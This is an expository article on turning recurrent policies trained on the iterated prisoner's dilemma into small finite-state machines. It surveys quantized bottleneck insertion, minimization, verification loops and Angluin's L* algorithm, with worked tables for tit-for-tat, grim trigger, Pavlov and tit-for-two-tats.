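# Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent policies trained on the iterated prisoner's dilemma

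## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, recurrent policies and finite-state machines

Finite-state machine extraction is a family of methods for turning a trained recurrent neural network into a small table of states and transitions. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next and uses it as memory. The vector may have dozens or hundreds of entries, and people can't tell what the network has retained by reading them. An extraction method replaces the vector with a handful of discrete states, so that a person can trace the network's behaviour on a diagram. The iterated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between two self-interested parties, is a good test case because game theorists have written strategies for it as finite-state machines since the 1980s, and extracted machines can be compared with these.

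### The game and its repetition

Two players each pick one of two moves, cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. Here "partner" means the other player, whether friendly or hostile. In each cell of the table, the player's own payoff comes first.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whether the opponent cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, but each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. These are the usual payoffs, and Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used them for a tournament of 176 strategies in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

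Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the problem if the players do not know which round is the last. If they do know, defection is the best move in that round whatever they did in the round before, so they have no reason to cooperate in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. The usual model has no final round and multiplies a payoff t rounds ahead by δ^t, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A strategy is a rule that gives a move after every possible history of play.

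If a player's moves do not depend on the history, the partner's current move cannot affect what the player does later. The partner then does best by defecting in every round, and the player does best by defecting back. Cooperation is worthwhile only if defecting now lowers the partner's later payoffs, which requires the player's later moves to depend on earlier ones. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) puts the minimum memory for this at one bit. One bit is enough for grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects once and then always defects, and for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

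How large the discount factor δ must be to sustain cooperation depends on which of these rules the partner follows. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ), while steady defection yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is worth 5/(1−δ²), which is more than steady cooperation whenever δ is below 2/3. Garrido-Merchán calculates that at δ = 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat gets 7.5 from always cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and 7.8125 from alternating. Despite this difference between the rules, two tit-for-tat players produce the same unbroken cooperation as two grim-trigger players.

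A cooperation rate is therefore a poor guide to strategy. The folk theorem for repeated games makes the difficulty worse, because it shows that if the players are patient enough, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both of them more than 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium. To learn how a trained network would treat a partner who defects, one has to look at the rule it follows.

### Recurrent policies

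In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A recurrent policy chooses them from a hidden state h, a vector of d real numbers, by way of two maps:

- a_t = π(h_t), from the hidden state to the move in round t;
- h_{t+1} = φ(h_t, o_t), from the hidden state and the observation o_t to the next hidden state.

In the repeated game, o_t might be the partner's move in round t. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) describes the two maps in this form. The map π is often a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, so strictly π gives a probability for each move. The map φ is often a gated unit such as an LSTM or a GRU, whose learned gates control how much of the old vector is kept at each update. Since each update builds on the last, h_t is a function of everything the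 network has observed so far, which makes a recurrent policy a strategy in the game theorist's sense.

*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) studies networks for this game that have only 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights, 1,024 of which connect the hidden units to one another. Each network receives the partner's previous move and a flag that marks the first round, so its hidden state must store any other information it needs about the past.

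Training by reinforcement learning starts from random weights. The network plays many games, drawing each move with the probabilities that π gives, and the training program records the payoffs. The program then adjusts the weights so that moves followed by a higher discounted total payoff than expected become more probable, and moves followed by a lower one become less probable. A move in round 20 may depend on information stored in the hidden state in round 3, so the program also has to carry the correction back through all the updates in between, which is called backpropagation through time. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train their recurrent policies this way with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far one batch of experience can shift the policy. The procedure doesn't favour discrete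 memory states, or a small number of them.

The training partner also matters, because the problem the network has to solve stays the same if the partner's strategy is fixed but changes during training if the partner is learning too. Some networks in this literature never learned from payoffs. Crayton's trained examples, for instance, were trained by gradient descent on recorded play by a machine chosen in advance, so the strategy was known before training began.

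### Moore machines and four familiar strategies

A Moore machine has the same two maps as a recurrent policy, with a finite set in place of the space of real vectors. It consists of

- a finite set of states Q, with a starting state q₀ in Q;
- a finite set of observations O and a finite set of moves A;
- an output function λ: Q → A, which gives each state one move;
- a transition function τ: Q × O → Q, which gives the next state.

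In round t the machine plays λ(q_t), receives observation o_t and goes to state τ(q_t, o_t). In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) modeled players as choosing machines of this kind, with the partner's move as the observation, instead of arbitrary strategies.

Four strategies recur throughout the literature on the game: tit-for-tat, grim trigger, tit-for-two-tats and Pavlov. The first two have already appeared. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. Pavlov repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). It became prominent after doing unexpectedly well in the evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993). Each machine below starts in state 0.

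| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if partner plays C | Next state if partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | C | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | D | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | C | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | D | 1 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 0 | C | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | D | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | C | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | C | 0 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 0 | 2 |

Pavlov's second row covers state 1, where the machine has just defected. If the partner cooperated, the payoff was 5, so the machine stays and defects again. If the partner defected, the payoff was 1, so it switches back to C.

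The three two-state machines have the same first row and differ only in their transitions from the defecting state. Tit-for-two-tats has two states that both cooperate, but they are separate because the machine responds differently to the opponent's next defection. It still cooperates if it was in state 0 and defects if it was in state 1. A state therefore determines both the machine's current move and everything it would do from that point on.

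Running the tables against one fixed sequence of partner moves gives the following play.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | D | C | D | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | C |

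Grim trigger and Pavlov make the same moves through round 5 and differ in round 6. Their tables differ only in the entry for when the machine and its partner both defect, which first happens in round 5.

### Mealy machines

In a Mealy machine the move depends on the current observation as well as the state, so the output function becomes ω: Q × O → A. Much of the prisoner's dilemma literature uses this form. In *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019), the observation is the partner's previous move and the output is the reply to it. Tit-for-tat then needs only one state, since the reply always equals the observation. The opening move must be specified separately, because in round one there is nothing to reply to. *Strategy Archetypes*, part of the documentation for the open-source Python strategy library Axelrod,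 therefore lists an initial move as a requirement alongside the transition table. Its worked example is a three-state machine that cooperates until the partner defects twice in a row and then defects forever. Rewritten as a Moore machine, it differs from tit-for-two-tats only in that state 2 leads back to itself even when the partner cooperates.

Mealy machines never need more states than Moore machines for the same behaviour and often need fewer, which is why Hudák and colleagues prefer them. Readers therefore need to know the type of machine to interpret a state count. The number of states also differs from memory depth, which is the number of past rounds a strategy needs to choose its next move.

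### What the player observes

All the tables so far use only the partner's last move as the observation. The other common choice is both players' last moves. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, call a strategy reactive if it depends only on the partner's previous move, and memory-one if it depends on both players' previous moves. They write a memory-one strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Pavlov is (1, 0, 0, 1). Of these, only tit-for-tat is reactive, because its entries do not change with the player's own move. Tit-for-two-tats cannot be written in this form, because the last round alone does not determine its move.

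Grim trigger and Pavlov can still be written as tables whose only input is the partner's move, because the state supplies the information missing from the observation. For example, a Pavlov machine in state 1 has just defected, so it doesn't need its own last move as an input. The number of states each strategy needs shows that a machine that observes more has less to store. The Mealy columns assume that the opening move is given separately.

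| Strategy | Moore, partner's move | Mealy, partner's move | Mealy, both moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A network that receives both players' last moves can play Pavlov without memory, but one that receives only its partner's last move has to store its own in the hidden state. Finding a "memory of its own defection" only in the second kind of network would therefore mostly reflect the designer's choice of inputs.

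The choice also affects behaviour when a player can make the wrong move by accident. Suppose a Pavlov player accidentally defects while the partner cooperates. If the transitions depend on both moves, the player defects again because defecting earned 5. If they depend only on the partner's move, the machine stays in state 0 and cooperates. The choice also changes how grim trigger responds to the player's own accidental defection. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in the chapter *Repeated Games*, first define grim trigger on both players' moves, so any outcome other than mutual cooperation, including one caused by the player's own lapse, starts permanent defection. When they later define machines on the partner's move alone, only the partner's defection starts it. They give the fuller version because a strategy in game theory must specify a move after every history, including those the strategy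 itself would never produce.

Without slips, the two versions play identically. But a network that samples its moves from a probability distribution is in much the same position as a player who slips, because it has no record of which move was sampled unless its own last move is among its inputs.

Some networks receive far more than the last round as input. The feedforward networks of Harper and colleagues take 17 hand-chosen features of the history, including the round number and the partner's total defections. They have no hidden state, so any memory they have comes from these inputs. A table of such a network's replies to the partner's last move would miss most of what it responds to.

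### From a network to a table

One practical reason to extract finite-state machines is that their payoffs are easier to calculate. Hudák and colleagues point out that the expected payoff of a recurrent policy generally has no closed form, so researchers estimate it by simulation. Two deterministic finite-state machines playing each other always fall into a repeating cycle, so researchers can calculate their payoffs exactly. Extracted machines can also be very small, at least on other tasks. For the Atari game Pong, Koul and colleagues obtained a perfect policy with 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations. They suggest that continuous memory often tracks a few discrete concepts, but acknowledge that not every network will have a compact description.

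It is harder to say what the table reveals about the network, partly because the play used to build it may not reach every state. When two grim-trigger machines meet, neither ever enters state 1, and Rubinstein observed that players would delete that state if each state lowered their payoff even slightly. A table built only from records of mutual cooperation would also lack that state, and would look the same whether the network followed grim trigger, tit-for-tat, Pavlov or unconditional cooperation.

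Even a table that predicts every move correctly doesn't settle how the network computes those moves. One network might store only the partner's last move in its hidden state, while another might also keep a running count of the partner's defections that never affects its play. Both would reduce to the two-state table for tit-for-tat after the usual clean-up step, which merges states that produce the same moves under every future sequence of observations. Crayton's experiments include real networks that play alike but differ inside. Some are built by a fixed recipe that leaves the machine's structure visible in the weights, some are the same networks with their hidden units shuffled, rescaled and padded, and some are trained by gradient descent. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that, on Atari games and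 control tasks, merging can join states that differ in meaning and so hide how a policy works. A correct table may therefore describe the network's computation or only summarize its moves.

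## Turning a recurrent policy into a machine with quantized bottlenecks

Researchers began extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, mostly from networks that classify strings of symbols. A typical method divided the space of hidden states into regions, using a grid or a clustering algorithm, and treated each region as a state. The resulting machine approximated the network but was separate from it. Koul and colleagues instead put the discrete states inside the network. They take a trained policy, add a component that restricts its memory to a finite set of values at every step, and read the machine's transition table from the modified network.

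Koul and colleagues first train an ordinary recurrent network, then use it as a guide for training one with discrete memory. They do this because they could not get a high-scoring network for Atari games by training with discrete memory from the start, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the same games.

### Recording play and training the bottleneck

First, the trained network plays many games while a program saves the observation o_t, the hidden state h_t and the observation features f_t at every step. The features are the numbers the network's early layers compute from a raw observation, such as a screen image.

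The next step is to train two quantized bottleneck networks (QBNs), one on the saved hidden states and one on the saved features. A QBN is a kind of autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder E compresses the input x into a short vector, and a decoder D expands the short vector to full length again. A QBN also rounds the short vector before decoding it:

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

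The quantize function rounds each entry of the encoder's output to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1, and the rounded vector is the code of x. A bottleneck with B entries has 3^B possible codes, which is 81 for B = 4 and 6,561 for B = 8. The decoder produces the same vector for all hidden states with the same code, so the QBN sorts a continuous space of hidden states into finitely many bins. Koul and colleagues chose three levels because a person might be able to read an entry as a negative, absent or positive influence.

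Training a QBN minimizes the reconstruction error, the difference between b(x) and x, without taking the network's moves into account. If a hidden state contains a count of the partner's defections that never affects play, the QBN may still give different counts different codes, because the count helps to reconstruct the vector. This is one reason the method usually finds many more codes than the strategy needs.

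The encoder's last layer has to produce numbers between −1 and 1. The usual function for this is tanh, but it is steep around zero, so the encoder has difficulty learning to produce values that round to 0. Koul and colleagues adopted a flatter function from a blog post by Silviu Pitis:

g(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

At x = 0 the slopes of the two terms are 1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel and the curve is flat. For large x the terms approach 1.5 and −0.5, so g approaches 1, as tanh does. An input of 0.2 gives about 0.03, while tanh gives 0.20. The output rounds to 0 for inputs from about −0.8 to 0.8, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

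A second difficulty is that rounding interferes with gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. An entry of 0.70 rounds to 1, and so does 0.69, so the small change has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero, and the encoder never learns. Koul and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named and compared with three alternatives in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. The program rounds as usual when it computes the output, but when it works backwards to find the corrections, it treats the rounding step as if it had passed its input on unchanged. If a value below 1 would improve the reconstruction, the correction lowers 0.70 slightly. After enough corrections, the entry drops below 0.5 and the code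 changes to 0. This gradient is biased, which Hudák and colleagues count among the method's weaknesses, but it was accurate enough to train the QBNs in all of Koul's experiments.

### Insertion and fine-tuning

Koul and colleagues then insert the hidden-state QBN into the loop that carries memory from one step to the next, and the other QBN between the features and the recurrent units. They compare the QBNs to wires. If both reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the network would behave exactly as before. When observations are already discrete and need no QBN, the modified policy works as follows:

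- c_t = quantize(E(h_t)) is the code in round t;
- a_t = π(D(c_t)) is the move;
- h_{t+1} = φ(D(c_t), o_t) is the next hidden state, which the encoder turns into the next code.

The network still computes with real numbers within a round, but it carries only the code forward to the next round. The network is therefore a Moore machine whose output and transition functions are neural networks, which Koul and colleagues call a Moore machine network.

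In practice, QBNs make reconstruction errors, which can build up because each update starts from the previous decoded vector. If the modified network performs noticeably worse, the researchers fine-tune it on the original's recorded play. They train it to match the original's probabilities for each move, which they found much more stable than training it to pick the same move. Probabilities also contain more information. Two networks that cooperate with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 have the same most likely move, but an opponent would see them behave very differently.

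However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting table describes the modified network. It describes the original only to the extent that the two agree.

### From codes to a minimal machine

To build the table, a program records each code, the observation that followed, the next code and the move while the modified network plays again. With p different codes and q different observations, the table has p rows and q columns.

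The last step, minimization, merges states with the same future behaviour. Koul and colleagues also merge observations that have the same effect in every state. To illustrate minimization, suppose a network for the prisoner's dilemma has a bottleneck with two entries, and play visits four of the nine possible codes, starting from the code in the first row.

| Code | Move | Next code if partner plays C | Next code if partner plays D |
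|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | C | (+1, +1) | (−1, 0) |
| (+1, +1) | C | (+1, +1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | D | (+1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | D | (+1, +1) | (−1, −1) |

Minimization starts by grouping the four codes by move, which gives a cooperating pair and a defecting pair. It then checks whether the codes in each pair go to the same pair after the same observation. They do, because observing C leads from any code to the cooperating pair, and observing D leads to the defecting pair. The four codes therefore reduce to two states, and the machine is tit-for-tat.

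If one entry is changed so that (−1, −1) leads to (−1, 0) when the partner cooperates, it takes two cooperative moves by the partner to restore cooperation from (−1, −1), but still only one from (−1, 0). The defecting codes no longer behave alike, so the minimal machine has three states. A single wrong entry can therefore change the number of states in the final machine.

Some entries in the transition table may also be missing, because play never produced that combination of code and observation. Koul and colleagues use a minimization algorithm that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for incomplete tables, which can merge two rows if they agree wherever both have entries. Where only one row has an entry, the merged row uses it, even though there was no evidence that the other row should respond the same way. This may be why minimization lowered scores in some later experiments, although it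 is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Danesh and colleagues reduced a machine from 1,426 states to 41, and its average score fell from 180 to 165. With a larger observation bottleneck, the score fell from 205 to 147.

### What the prisoner's dilemma makes simpler

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the hidden state needs a QBN, because the observation is already C or D, or one of four outcomes if the input includes both players' moves. An Atari network takes images as input, so it also needs a QBN to reduce them to a manageable set of symbols. Omitting the observation QBN removes one source of reconstruction error, and the transition table has only two or four columns.

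Because the next code depends only on the current code and the observation, a program can fill in the whole table. It starts with the opening code, runs the network once with C and once with D, and records the results. It then does the same for every new code that appears, until it has reached every state the machine can enter. Hudák and colleagues fill in their tables similarly, running their network on every combination of memory state and observation and then deleting the states that the machine cannot reach.

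A complete table can still be misleading. The QBN learned to reconstruct hidden states that came up in recorded play. If the partners in those games rarely defected, the decoder may poorly reconstruct the hidden states that follow a defection, and the corresponding entries would reflect the QBN's errors more than the original network's strategy. The recorded games therefore need to include varied partner behaviour. For the same reason, Koul and colleagues recorded their Atari networks in games where 30% of the moves after a random starting point were random.

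### Tests with known answers

Before testing the method on Atari, Koul and colleagues tried it on two sets of problems for which they already knew the smallest correct machine. Neither set involves the prisoner's dilemma, but both show how reliably the method recovers a machine when one exists.

The first set, the Mode Counter tasks, is designed to require different kinds of memory. The environment is always in one of four hidden modes, and the player has one correct action for each. The player earns a reward at the end of an episode if it chose correctly at every step. The player's only observation is a number between 0 and 1. At some steps the number falls in the current mode's quarter of that range, which reveals the mode, and at others it is random.

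- In Amnesia, the number reveals the mode at every step, so the player needs no memory of earlier steps.
- In Blind, the number is never informative, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the player can succeed by counting.
- In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and the number reveals it only at the first. The player has to remember the mode and count the steps until the next one.

The networks had 8 hidden units and learned by imitating the optimal policy, which all of them did perfectly on the training data. The hidden-state bottleneck and the observation bottleneck each had either 4 or 8 entries, which gave four settings per task.

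| Task | Codes seen in play | States after minimization | Observations after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 12–13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10 (50 in one setting) | 4 |

In 11 of the 12 settings, the result was the smallest correct machine. (The table omits the number of codes for one Blind setting, which Koul and colleagues give as 5 before minimization and 10 after. Merging cannot add states, so the 5 is probably a misprint.) Fine-tuning was sometimes essential. In one Blind setting, it raised the score from 0.78 after insertion to 1.

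The exception was Tracker with 4 entries in both bottlenecks, where the machine had 50 states instead of 10 and scored 98%. Performance stayed perfect when either QBN was inserted alone, so Koul and colleagues attribute the result to the combined error of the two. A network for the prisoner's dilemma has only one QBN, so it would avoid this particular problem.

The extracted machines also show what type of memory a policy uses. In the Amnesia machine, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state. The Blind machine has only one observation symbol, so its observations cannot affect it. Among prisoner's dilemma strategies, tit-for-tat has the Amnesia pattern, since C always leads to state 0 and D to state 1. A player who always defects, or who alternates between C and D regardless of the partner, has the Blind pattern. Grim trigger and Pavlov have neither, because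 their next state depends on both the current state and the partner's move.

The second set, the seven Tomita grammars, is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Each grammar is a rule that accepts some strings of 0s and 1s and rejects the rest. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and has two possible actions, accept and reject. The input is already discrete, so the researchers used a QBN with 8 or 16 entries only for the hidden state. The networks had 10 hidden units and were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols.

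| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Codes → states, 8 entries | Codes → states, 16 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 192 → 115 | 316 → 4 |
| 6 | Number of 1s minus number of 0s divisible by 3 | 100 → 12 | 518 → 11 |
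| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

Two of these grammars are equivalent to prisoner's dilemma strategies if 1 stands for cooperation by the partner, 0 for defection by the partner, and "accept" for cooperation by the network. Grammar 1 is grim trigger. Grammar 4 cooperates until the partner defects three times in a row, then defects forever. The method recovered both machines exactly at both bottleneck sizes, which shows that a QBN can recover grim trigger from a recurrent network that has learned it. These networks learned from labelled strings rather than payoffs, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces such tidy memories.

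Grammar 5 is more troubling. The original network classified every test string correctly, and the smallest correct machine has 4 states. The method found that machine with a 16-entry bottleneck, but with 8 entries the modified network classified only 96% of strings correctly after fine-tuning, and minimization could not get below 115 states. Minimization merges states only if their behavior matches exactly, so a few wrong transitions can prevent dozens of merges. The larger bottleneck started with more codes, 316 compared with 192, but they behaved consistently and merged into 4 states. Koul and colleagues mention only grammar 6 as an exception in their text, but their results table shows that grammar 5 is one too.

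A large extracted machine is weak evidence of a complicated strategy. If a network trained on the prisoner's dilemma gives a machine with 100 states, a larger bottleneck is the first thing to try.

Grammar 6 needs a different explanation. It requires only three states, one for each remainder after division by 3, but the method gave 11 or 12. The original network and the 11-state machine were both only 99% accurate, so the machine may be a fair description of a network that had not quite learned the rule.

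### Atari

Koul and colleagues also applied the method to six Atari games, for which nobody knew the correct machine in advance. The networks had 32 hidden units, and the hidden-state bottlenecks had 64 or 128 entries. In Pong, play produced about 380 codes, which minimization reduced to 3 states in three of the four settings and 4 in the other. The machines kept the original network's perfect score of 21. The three-state machine had the Amnesia pattern, so the Pong policy reacted to the current observation and made no real use of its memory. In Bowling and Freeway the machines had a single observation symbol, so the policies ignored the screen. The Bowling policy played a fixed opening sequence and then repeated a loop of actions, a pattern that is hard to notice by watching it play.

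The results for Breakout and Space Invaders were worse. In Breakout, the extracted machines scored between 377 and 423, compared with 773 for the original network, because the QBNs reconstructed some rare but important situations badly.

### Extraction with formal verification

In Koul's method, the researcher chooses the bottleneck size, and grammar 5 shows that this choice can matter a lot. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, made the choice part of a loop. They wanted a controller that provably meets a requirement, such as reaching a target with probability at least 0.9. They worked with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are environments with known rules whose current state the player cannot fully see. The observations are discrete, so they too used only one QBN.

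Each pass through the loop has four steps.

1. Extract a controller using a bottleneck with B entries, which allows at most 3^B states. Each state assigns probabilities to the actions instead of fixing one action.
2. Combine the controller with the model of the environment. Only chance then remains, so the combination is a Markov chain, and a program called a model checker can calculate the exact probability of meeting the requirement by solving a system of linear equations.
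3. If the controller meets the requirement, stop. Otherwise, list the critical situations, meaning the combinations of controller state and environment state that are responsible for the failure.
4. Measure how undecided the controller is in those situations, using the average entropy of its action probabilities. This is 0 if it always picks one action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. If the entropy is high, the network has probably seen too few situations of this kind, so train it further on games that start there. If the entropy is low, add an entry to the bottleneck and extract again.

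The reasoning behind step 4 is that a low entropy means the network has settled on an action, so the failure is more likely to come from a controller with too little memory. (One passage of the 2020 paper states this rule the wrong way round, but its worked example and the later journal version agree on the version given here.)

In the worked example, a player starts in one of three positions that look identical and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-state controller that always moves up succeeds a third of the time. Its entropy is 0, so the procedure adds memory. A two-state controller can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

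On larger navigation problems the extracted controllers stayed small. In a grid with 625 positions, a controller with 16 states reached the goal at an expected cost of 35, while one with 24 states and a hand-designed memory structure had a cost of 531. In the largest problem, with about 160,000 states, a controller with 9 states reached its target without hitting an obstacle with probability 0.98. PRISM-POMDP, a solver that computes near-optimal policies, ran out of memory on a version with only 625 states. Verification was fast. In one 312-second run that Carr and colleagues broke down by component, verification took about 2 seconds and training the network took 206.

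Carr and colleagues describe the controllers as within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly right for the two smallest mazes and the two smallest grids. In the next size up, the controllers' costs were 9 to 10% above the best solver's (13.29 against 12.04 in the maze, and 5.91 against 5.42 in the grid).

The guarantee also applies only to the extracted controller and does not carry over to the network, as Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) point out in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. That is enough for someone who plans to use the controller and discard the network, but a proof about the controller helps someone understand the network only to the extent that the two match. The loop also retrains the network whenever the entropy is high, so the final controller may come from a network that plays differently from the original.

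The verification step would transfer easily to the prisoner's dilemma, though Carr and colleagues did not try it. If the partner follows a known finite-state machine, the partner's current state is the hidden part of the environment. A model checker could then calculate the probability that an extracted controller ever defects first against tit-for-tat, or the controller's expected payoff against Pavlov.

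How well the approach scales is disputed. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the discretization grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which would restrict the approach to small networks. Hudák and colleagues make a similar complaint about the number of memory states, and their replacement for the QBN chooses directly among a fixed number of states. However, the exponential figure is an upper limit, and far fewer codes may occur in play. A bottleneck with 64 entries has about 3 × 10^30 possible codes, but fewer than 400 of them occurred in Pong. Networks for the prisoner's dilemma can be as small as Crayton's, with 32 hidden units, and they receive only a few different observations, so the accuracy of their codes is likely to be a bigger problem than the number.

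## Building the machine from queries and merged histories

Several other extraction methods need no bottleneck. They start from histories and work out which ones belong to the same machine state.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which gives the criterion for merging histories. Two histories are equivalent if the player makes the same moves after both, whatever the partner does next. Under tit-for-two-tats, the partner histories C and DDC are equivalent, because the final cooperation resets the count of defections. D and DD are not equivalent, because the player cooperates after D and defects after DD. A finite-state machine can reproduce a strategy exactly if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class.

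It is impossible to check every continuation, so query learning tries a few well-chosen ones. Clustering instead compares hidden states, since a network that reaches exactly the same hidden state after two histories must respond the same way to any continuation.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

The standard query-learning algorithm is L*, from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). It uses two kinds of query, described here for a network that plays the prisoner's dilemma.

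- In a membership query, the algorithm submits a history and receives the network's next move. The name comes from the original setting, where the answer is whether a string belongs to a language.
- In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits a complete machine. The reply is either that the machine is correct or a counterexample, which is a history after which the machine and the network choose different moves.

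A program can easily answer a membership query by feeding the partner's moves to the network and taking the network's more probable move as the reply. But these queries aren't enough to identify the machine, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers (University of Warsaw lecture notes). For example, a network might play tit-for-two-tats for 50 rounds and then defect forever, and no query shorter than 50 rounds would reveal the change.

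L* records the network's moves in a table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the network's move after that history followed by that continuation. L* treats histories with identical rows as the same state.

Suppose the network plays tit-for-two-tats. L* starts with the empty history and one column for the empty continuation, so each entry is the network's next move. The network cooperates at the start, after C and after D. These three rows are identical, so L* builds a one-state candidate machine that always cooperates. The equivalence query returns the counterexample DD, after which the network defects.

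The proposed machine wrongly treats the history D as equivalent to the empty history. The network cooperates after a single D and defects after DD, so appending the continuation D separates the two histories. L* gives D its own row and adds the continuation D as a column. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* proves that a counterexample of length n always yields a separating continuation, which a binary search can find with about log n membership queries.

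With the new column, the history DD has the row (D, D), which matches neither existing state, so L* adds it as a third state. It then checks where C and D lead from each state.

| History | Network's next move | Network's move after one more D | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | C | C | 0 |
| D | C | D | 1 |
| DD | D | D | 2 |
| C | C | C | 0 |
| DC | C | C | 0 |
| DDC | C | C | 0 |
| DDD | D | D | 2 |

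Adding one move to any state's history now produces a history that matches an existing state, so the table is closed and L* can read the transitions from it. For example, DDC has the same row as the empty history, so cooperation leads from state 2 to state 0. The result is the three-state machine for tit-for-two-tats, which a second equivalence query confirms. The whole process requires the network's moves after only 11 different histories, none longer than four moves.

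If the smallest correct machine has m states and there are k possible observations, L* needs at most m equivalence queries and at most m²(1 + k) membership queries to fill the table. For this example, the limit is 27 membership queries. L* never builds a machine with more than m states, because it separates two histories only after the network has responded to them differently.

### Standing in for the equivalence query

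Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a real network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) approximates the answer by building a second, rougher machine from the hidden states. The method divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as a state. Starting from the initial hidden state, it feeds in each possible observation, records which regions the resulting hidden states fall into, and repeats this for each new region. The first hidden state to reach a region determines that region's move and transitions.

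If both machines matched the network, they would also match each other, so the program steps through them together and checks for two kinds of conflict.

- The network's move in some hidden state differs from the L* machine's move. The history that led there is a counterexample.
- One region corresponds to two different states of the L* machine. Some continuation must separate those states, because L* always proposes minimal machines. The program runs the network on both histories followed by that continuation. If the L* machine predicted either move wrongly, the program has found a counterexample. If both predictions were right, the region is too coarse, so the program splits it and starts the comparison again.

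The program splits a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary around a group of points. Each split adds only one region, so the number of regions doesn't depend on the length of the hidden vector.

The tit-for-two-tats example shows where this can go wrong. The program begins with a single region. When L* proposes "always cooperate", the program examines only the opening hidden state and the ones after C and D. The network cooperates in all three, so the program finds no conflict and would accept the wrong machine. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supply two histories to check at every equivalence query, one for each output. Here the shortest history that produces a defection is DD, which is a counterexample to "always cooperate".

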